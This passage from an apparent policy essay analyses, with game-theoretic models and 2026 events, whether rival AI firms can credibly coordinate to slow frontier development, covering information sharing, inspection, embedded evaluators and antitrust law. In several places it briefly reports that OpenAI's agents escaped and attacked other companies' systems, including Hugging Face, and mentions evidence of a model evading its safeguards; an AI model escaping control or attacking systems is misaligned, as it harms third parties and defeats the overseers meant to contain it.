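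A time limit also makes an initiative easier to fake. An unconditional racer with the same monthly loss would accept up to six and a half months of restraint for the same chance of exploiting B afterwards. B might reasonably be unmoved by an initiative short enough for A to risk, unless B knew that an unconditional racer would lose considerably more from delay.

### The naval agreement of 1935

Baliga and Sjöström compare two British attempts to limit a naval race with Germany. In 1912 the British hoped to avoid an arms race in battleships through friendly and sincere talks, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. The British intended to build only if Germany did not seem conciliatory. Germany took a hard line, and an arms race followed.

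In 1935 the British tried much the same approach with Adolf Hitler, and Germany seemed more accommodating. The two countries agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. The British worried that they could not easily assess Hitler's true military strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler never intended to respect the agreement and later abandoned it. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, boasted in 1940 that Germany's enemies had "let us slip through the risky zone" while it rearmed.

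In the terms of Baliga and Sjöström's model, Hitler was a very tough player who said Dove. Germany's hostile reply in 1912 did Britain less harm in one respect, because the British then knew what to expect. The model implies that such deception will sometimes happen even when trusting a Dove is the right policy, so the outcome in 1935 does not by itself prove that the British were wrong to take the chance. That depends on how likely Hitler's good faith seemed at the time and how much they stood to lose. Jervis thought the British had been too ready to believe in his good faith.

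The agreement was also a poor test of Hitler's intentions. A limit on fleet size doesn't restrict a navy until its fleet reaches that size, so a ruler who meant to break the limit later could sign as readily as one who meant to keep it. An AI firm's promise to pause at some future level of capability has the same weakness until the firm's models reach that level.

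## What information to share and how to check it

Promises and gestures still leave a rival guessing at a firm's motives. Verified information would reduce that guesswork. But information helps only if it corrects the belief that is making the rival race, and some kinds of information can make a race more dangerous.

### Four kinds of information

Firms could share information about their intentions, their current conduct, their capabilities and the risks of the technology. Each could correct a different mistake.

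| Information | Example | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | A board's plan for what to do if rivals slow down | The rival would race even if we held back |
| Current conduct | Records of training runs and delays | The rival is racing now |
| Capabilities | Test results for an unreleased model | The rival is about to overtake us |
| Risks | Evidence that a model evades its safeguards | The danger is small enough to accept |

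Evidence about a rival's conduct helps a firm in an assurance game most directly, because the firm's choice depends on what the rival will do. A firm that could confirm every month that its rival was holding back would not need to know whether the rival did so out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. But conduct can change quickly, so the firm would have to keep checking. Intentions are a better guide to the future, but nobody can inspect them directly.

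Knowing a rival's capabilities can end a false alarm, as it did with the missile gap, but it doesn't reveal the rival's intentions.

Evidence about risk can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, the payoffs were 5 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. Suppose new evidence of danger lowers these to 3, 1 and −1, while the payoff for mutual restraint stays at 4. Restraint alone is worth less than before because a disaster at the rival would hurt both firms. The firms are now in an assurance game with a belief threshold of two-thirds. But both firms have to see the evidence, and each has to know that the other has seen it, because if only A sees it, A still expects B to race.

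### Why knowing a rival's capabilities can increase the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

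A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The next table applies the model's formulas to two teams. It shows the chance of a disaster when neither team knows either team's capability, when each knows only its own, and when each knows both.

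| Enmity | *μ* | Know neither | Know only their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These figures are high partly because a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. The differences between the columns are more informative than the figures themselves.

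If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. A reckless winner is unlikely when *μ* is large, because a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. The chance that both teams fall in the bottom quarter of the range is one in sixteen.

If each team knows both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong the two teams are. The chance that their capabilities differ by less than a quarter of the range is about 44 per cent. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, it sets its safety at 0.6. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and would succeed about 30 per cent of the time. It does as well by letting the leader win, because the leader succeeds 60 per cent of the time and that success is worth half as much to the laggard as its own. If the lead were only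 0.1, the leader could set its safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it.

The last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is low, a small lead lets the leader be careful, and a team that knows it has one need not worry about imaginary rivals. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when both enmity and *μ* are low, and more secrecy when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

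Every team in this model knows exactly how much its rivals dislike losing. No team mistakes a rival that would hold back if others did for one that would race regardless, so the model can't show what would happen if firms corrected that mistake. Its warning applies to information about capabilities, not intentions or conduct.

### When luck decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption in a model of two states. They added a number, *m*, for how strongly the scores determine the winner. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

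More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. Decisiveness also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Public knowledge of how close two states are can either intensify or calm a race between them. If they learn they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead, while if they learn they are far apart, they have less reason to compete. The calming effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, because neither state then gains much by cutting safety, even in a close race. When small leads are decisive, public knowledge does more to intensify the race.

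In both models, greater enmity raises the danger, and a race in which nobody knows any capability, even their own, is never more dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own. The models differ on public knowledge because *Racing to the Precipice* covers only races that the side with the higher score always wins. It found an exception for rivals with little enmity, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add one for bitter rivals in races that the higher-scoring side might lose.

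They illustrate their results with four cases. The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was in a close race, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, hurried the American satellite programme. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. In the missile race, the United States built faster because it wrongly believed it was far behind. Most states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. Other explanations fit some of these cases just as well, since many signatories, for example, have never wanted nuclear weapons.

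Another result seems especially relevant to AI. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because a side that is more careful bears all of the resulting loss of speed but gets only part of the benefit. This can cut safety by up to half when nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and the loser's carelessness matters as much as the winner's.

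AI firms already know a good deal about each other's released models, and the leading firms are close in capability. If they also think a small lead will be decisive, both game-theoretic models imply that telling each other more about their unreleased systems would be risky. This belief can make sharing just as risky even if it is false, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress.

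A leader might do better to share some of its knowledge in exchange for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When being ahead is very valuable, whether it can hold without enforcement depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

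### When to accept inspection

A firm also has to consider how a rival would use what it learned. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms inspections, a small country invests in a weapons programme that may fail. A major power can see how much the country invests, but not whether it has the weapons. The country can let in inspectors, who never make mistakes. The major power then decides whether to attack.

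A country gains nothing from secrecy if it knows whether the power it faces is fearful or greedy. A fearful power attacks if it thinks the country is too likely to be armed, so the country should invite inspectors whenever it is unarmed. Refusing them would amount to admitting that it had weapons. A greedy power wants the country's resources and attacks if it thinks the country is likely to be defenceless, so the country should show any weapons it has. Otherwise the power will take its silence as a sign of weakness.

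Hiding whether it is armed can protect a country that doesn't know which kind of power it faces. Suppose a greedy power attacks if it sees less than a 30 per cent chance that the country is armed, and a fearful one attacks if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance. The country can invest just enough to have a 30 per cent chance of being armed and refuse all inspections, so that neither kind of power attacks. Compulsory inspections would end this peace, since a fearful power would attack if the country were armed and a greedy one would attack if it were not. Baliga and Sjöström note that Saddam Hussein concealed whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, both when it had them and later when it did not.

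Doubt does not always protect the country. If the greedy power attacked when investment was below 60 per cent and the fearful one attacked when it was above 30 per cent, no level of investment would deter both.

Among AI firms, speeding up takes the place of attacking. A firm that is holding back would gain by proving it to a fearful rival, which races only to keep up. But a greedy rival would see the same proof as a chance to overtake. A firm that wrongly believes its rivals will race no matter what will therefore hide its restraint, and fearful rivals will keep racing because they can't see it. Opening every firm to inspection at the same time would reduce this problem, because no firm could exploit a rival's restraint without others finding out.

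### The channels firms have

By 2026 AI firms had several channels for sharing information, but most dealt with risks or capabilities. The table shows what a rival could learn from each channel.

| Channel | What it mainly reveals | Who finds out | Does a rival learn of restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities | Member firms | Rarely |
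| Government institutes | How models perform in safety and security tests | The developer and the government, sometimes the public | Only if someone announces a delay |
| Cross-company evaluations | How a rival's models behave | The firms involved, and the public if they publish | No |
| Incident reports | Failures of control | Regulators or the public | Only if the report mentions a pause |
| Embedded evaluators | Conduct inside the firm, including during training | The evaluators | Yes, if the evaluators may report it |

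Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information can correct a firm's view of the risks, but a member could share every danger it found and still race.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested some firms' models before release. A rival that reads their findings may learn that a model is dangerous or better than expected, but usually won't learn whether the developer took an extra three months to work on safety.

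In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so neither firm learned what the other was holding back. The exercise did show that two rivals could cooperate on safety without a law requiring it.

Incident reports that go only to officials cannot create common knowledge of a danger among AI firms, because rivals do not see them. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a system for reporting serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and exempted the reports from public records requests.

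Public reports can change minds at other firms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems. He argues that every frontier firm should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it, and says Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. If he means this, learning about a rival's failure changed his view of the payoffs, though not necessarily of the rival.

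### What embedded evaluators could verify

Amodei's essay also proposes the arrangement most likely to show that a firm is holding back. Each frontier firm would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the firm kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

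Even imperfect evaluators could build a lot of trust. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is holding back. If A is holding back, the evaluators would confirm it 95 per cent of the time, and if A is secretly racing, they would be fooled 20 per cent of the time. A report that A is holding back would then raise B's estimate to about 83 per cent, well above the two-thirds that B might need to hold back too. If A could fool the evaluators half the time, the same report would raise the estimate to only about 66 per cent, and B would still race.

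Evaluators could also avoid the danger described in *Racing to the Precipice* by confirming that a firm was keeping to an agreed pace without telling rivals how capable its unreleased models were. Rivals would not learn whether the firm was just ahead of them or just behind.

The firm would need to make a commitment precise enough to check. Amodei describes pacing as taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard models. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a firm had done that, but not about whether it had kept to a limit on computing power or waited 60 days before a release. It also matters who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. If they can report only to the firm they evaluate, its rivals will learn nothing except that it has evaluators.

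### What competition law allows

Rivals that tell each other how fast they are developing products may break competition law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition (or "antitrust") statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could look like an agreement of that kind.

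The antitrust risk depends on what the firms agree to do. A firm that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement. Sharing a warning about a dangerous capability does not limit what anyone sells, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Exchanging release dates or development schedules is closer to what a cartel does. Even so, Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter firms from joint testing and information sharing that would clearly do good.

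Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the risk would be small if each firm decided for itself whether to pause, greater if each firm signed a contract with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses, and greatest if the firms made a formal agreement with each other.

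Commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating all make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the firms had an agreement. The information that would most reassure a rival is therefore among the most legally risky to exchange.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a firm's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom federal officials cannot stop. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google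 made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a suit already brought against the four companies, which accuses them of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

### The request for an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown. Other proposals are narrower. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill to protect legitimate collaboration on AI security risks. An earlier Lawfare article by Felstead suggested copying the exemption that already lets companies share cybersecurity information.

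Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors, though this was his personal opinion and he did not name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

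Firms in an assurance game might like mutual restraint best because it would let them spend less and charge more, not because it would be safer. Evidence that they wanted a joint slowdown would not show which motive they had, and the motive would matter to a regulator even if it did not matter to a rival.

Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether firms needed special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Some recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another said the major developers had already shown that safety was not their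 motive, and preferred regulation in advance.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, similarly argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The agencies may clarify how much room companies have. They were revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them.

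Guidance would help less with a formal pause than with shared safety research, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Firms that obeyed it would not be conspiring and would have less need to trust each other. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

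Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News. He is right about anything a firm can do alone, including admitting evaluators, which he said OpenAI would do. But firms have good legal reasons to hesitate over a joint speed limit. A request for an exemption takes little effort and has a good chance of being refused, so even a firm that had no intention of slowing down could make one. A firm would give better evidence that it meant to slow down by letting evaluators in and allowing them to publish what they find.

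## What followed when AI firms publicly endorsed slowing down

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI firms endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. If their firms had been racing because each thought the others would never want to slow down, they now had reason to reconsider. The firms' behaviour over the next twelve weeks is an imperfect test of whether misjudgement drives the race, because the evidence of danger, the politics of AI and the firms' finances were all changing at the same time, and outsiders could see only the restraint that firms chose to announce.

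### What each account predicts

The table shows what should happen under each account once leaders know that their rivals also say they want to slow down.

| Account | What the endorsements teach a rival | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception, now corrected | Other firms would hold back if they were sure of their rivals | Firms slow down, and a step by one firm brings similar steps from others |
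| Justified distrust | Very little, because a firm that meant to race would say the same | Firms that want mutual restraint ask for proof and risk only small steps, which rivals may not match |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Nothing that affects the best choice | No firm gives up ground, though all may support rules that bind everyone |

An endorsement should change a rival's mind only if a firm that planned to race would probably not have given one. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is a conditional restrainer. If conditional restrainers would endorse a slowdown 95 per cent of the time and unconditional racers only 20 per cent, B's endorsement raises A's estimate to 76 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game. But if voters and politicians are pressing every firm to sound cautious, unconditional racers might endorse a slowdown 80 per cent of the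 time. A's estimate then rises only to 44 per cent, so A keeps racing.

Some behaviour fits more than one of the three accounts. Even firms that trusted each other completely might need months to agree on what to limit, and competition law makes it risky for them to discuss it. A firm might call for legislation under any of the three. Matching is more revealing, because if one firm takes a step that puts it at a disadvantage and its rivals soon do the same, they are acting as conditional restrainers would.

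### Nine hours on 12 September

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

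Amodei's plan had three steps. First, frontier firms would admit embedded evaluators. Second, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, but left any limit on speed to the second, which needs the whole industry. He also wrote that American firms can slow down only as far as the United States' lead over China allows.

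The other three men endorsed less than this. Musk did not say which of Amodei's proposals he thought were right. His company sells data centre capacity to Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), so he had a reason to be agreeable to Amodei. Hassabis approved of the direction but made no commitment. He had already said at Davos that a slower pace might be good if firms could coordinate, so his rivals learned little new.

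Altman went further and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He later explained that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, and that pacing would be "well worth this cost". This is close to the definition of restraint used here, but Altman did not say how much slower OpenAI would go.

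The same ABC News article reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. When most firms are under pressure to agree, a refusal can be more informative than an endorsement. In the invented example above, 5 per cent of conditional restrainers and 20 per cent of unconditional racers would decline to endorse a slowdown, so a refusal lowers A's estimate from 40 per cent to 14 per cent. Zuckerberg may have had other reasons, such as confidence that Meta could make its models safe on its own. But after he spoke, rivals that would hold back only if every frontier firm did had less reason to expect that to happen.

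The firms already knew much of what they learned about each other that day. Axios reported that Altman had told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in an essay with a section on pacing AI that improves itself (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported working with other frontier firms with or without the government's help. On 11 September *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, although getting them to agree might be difficult.

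That meeting took place before Amodei's essay, so Altman was not just repeating a popular line when he endorsed pacing the next day. The timing also means that any correction of Anthropic's beliefs about OpenAI should have started before 12 September, so nobody can measure it by comparing the firms' conduct before and after that date.

### What the firms did next

The main public steps came in two bursts, with a run of new models and a share sale in between.

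| Date | Firm | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised to admit embedded evaluators |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Postponed its share offering beyond 2026 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Listed its shares and raised $81 billion |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model and announced a 14-day wait before using new models for some research |
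| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed safety thresholds for all developers |

Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Postponing the public offering spared OpenAI, for a while, from shareholders who might punish it for slowing down, though it did not itself slow work on any model. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that even firms that sincerely wanted to slow down would face a strong incentive not to. AI stocks fell in the days after the endorsements.

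By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as support for similar steps across the industry. As recently as September, ABC News had listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Such an accord could help with assurance if it led every firm to admit evaluators at once, because no firm would have to do so alone.

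Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November. Both models were probably far along in development by 12 September, so the releases do not prove that the firms had ignored their own statements.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

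A firm can go twice as fast as it did last year and still be holding back, if its tools would have let it go three times as fast. This makes restraint even harder for a rival to recognise than in a slower-moving industry. A competitor that read METR's estimate would have learned that Anthropic was speeding up, but not whether it could have gone faster.

### How much Anthropic gave up on 30 November

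Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams advancing the frontier to safety projects. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

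For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic called the wait an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier firm to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

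Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its model that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if developers keep to it as AI takes over AI research, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

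*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and reaches similar results, finding that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued in September that slowing down by a year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

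The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the November essay. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the essay, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Amodei and his critics could both be right, since he was describing how Anthropic lost ground to competitors and they were describing the effect on the technology. The lost ground matters more to a rival trying to judge Anthropic's intentions. Rivals can learn a great deal about a firm from a step that does little for safety, as long as a firm determined to race would not have taken it.

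It is not clear that the delay meets this test. Anthropic had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier, so it could better afford a delay than a firm short of money. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice, although share prices move for many reasons, particularly in a company's first weeks on the market.

The transfer of staff and the pause in releases are harder to explain as gestures, because Anthropic gives up research or revenue while they last. The strength of the 14-day wait is that an evaluator inside the firm could easily check it.

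### Whether rivals matched it

OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made within hours of Anthropic's, is the clearest example of one firm matching another. The corrected-misperception account predicts this behaviour, but admitting evaluators does not slow a firm down, and a firm with little to hide might welcome them anyway.

None of Anthropic's competitors appears to have announced a similar delay or waiting period by 5 December. Five days is a short time to rearrange a training schedule, so their silence is weak evidence of refusal. The eleven weeks before 30 November are more informative. Three firms had welcomed Amodei's essay, but neither they nor Anthropic publicly set a limit on their own speed in that time.

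On 30 November OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay, so it was probably not a reply. OpenAI wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The first safety check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

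OpenAI argued that a firm that slows down alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's post. Under shared rules, each firm would know more about what its rivals had to do. A firm willing to slow down if its rivals did would make the same argument. But OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or what evidence a firm would need to pass it, so the rules were not yet specific enough for a developer to follow or break.

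Part of the difficulty is technical, because firms can't agree to stop at a given level of capability without a common way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. In October Altman had described to employees three proposals for pacing that the industry was discussing, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree on one. Even firms that fully trusted each other would have this problem, so slow progress on an agreement doesn't necessarily show distrust.

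OpenAI could also claim to have gone first. It noted in its November post that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this weakened its competitive position. On this view, Anthropic was slow to match OpenAI. But Amodei gave a different reason for Anthropic's delay, saying it was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety. Each firm had now slowed some of its work, at different times and for its own stated reasons. If each thinks it has already made the first concession, each may wait for the other to make the next.

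### A changed view of the danger

The firms may have changed their minds about AI rather than about each other. On 18 August, more than three weeks before the endorsements, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave two reasons for concern. One was that its escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident disclosed in July. The other was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had by then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

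The simplest explanation for the pause is that racing had become less attractive to OpenAI, whatever its rivals did. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The slowdown delayed Astra only briefly. Customers were using it by 11 September, so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. A firm short of computing power may also lose less by training more slowly, since it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

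Amodei's account of why he changed his mind is also about danger. His two reasons, faster AI-driven research and the OpenAI incident, concern the technology and not the trustworthiness of his competitors. He added that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks to come. He gave this, rather than distrust of rivals, as his objection to pausing at that time.

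In payoff terms, Amodei was saying that mutual restraint was worth less in 2023. Suppose it was worth 2.5 to a firm then, while racing alone was worth 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. The firm would have raced even if it were certain its rival would hold back. If having better models to study raises the value of mutual restraint to 4, the same firm is in an assurance game, where it prefers to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above two-thirds. The firm's preferences have changed without it learning anything about its rival.

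This weakens the claim that the firms had misjudged each other all along. If they all preferred to race in 2023, each was right to expect the others to race. But it suggests how a misperception could arise in 2026. A firm's long-accurate belief about a rival becomes false when the rival changes its mind, and stays uncorrected until the rival communicates the change convincingly. If the summer's events changed several firms' preferences at about the same time, each would have known about its own change before learning of the others'. Public endorsements would then be informative, even though the mistake they corrected was only a few weeks old.

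### Elections, investors and market position

The endorsements also suited the firms politically. They came 51 days before the midterm elections, in the same week that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. A firm that intended to race regardless of what its rivals did would have had the same motive to endorse slowing down.

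That same night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the calls to slow down were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules in the firms' own favour) or "an election-season psyop".

Altman said a few days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law, which partly answered Sacks's challenge, though Altman did not address him. Anthropic answered it more directly on 30 November with measures that no law required. These came nearly four weeks after the election, too late to influence voters. They are weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because Amodei announced them in an essay that also set out the laws he wanted Congress to pass.

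The test is also unfair to a conditional restrainer, which would fail it however sincerely it wanted everyone to slow down.

Other critics focused on who stood to gain. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop the free sharing of models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Dave Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, made a fuller case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He thought Amodei's concern was sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He argued that Anthropic was winning the race, that all of the proposals would benefit it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares two months later, while OpenAI postponed its offering.

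Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. Evaluators at an AI firm would work beside employees whose starting salaries can reach about $400,000. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much, he expected them to apply for jobs at the firm. If the industry's funders paid them equally well, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compared the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen. If he is right, rival firms should give little weight to a clean report from such evaluators.

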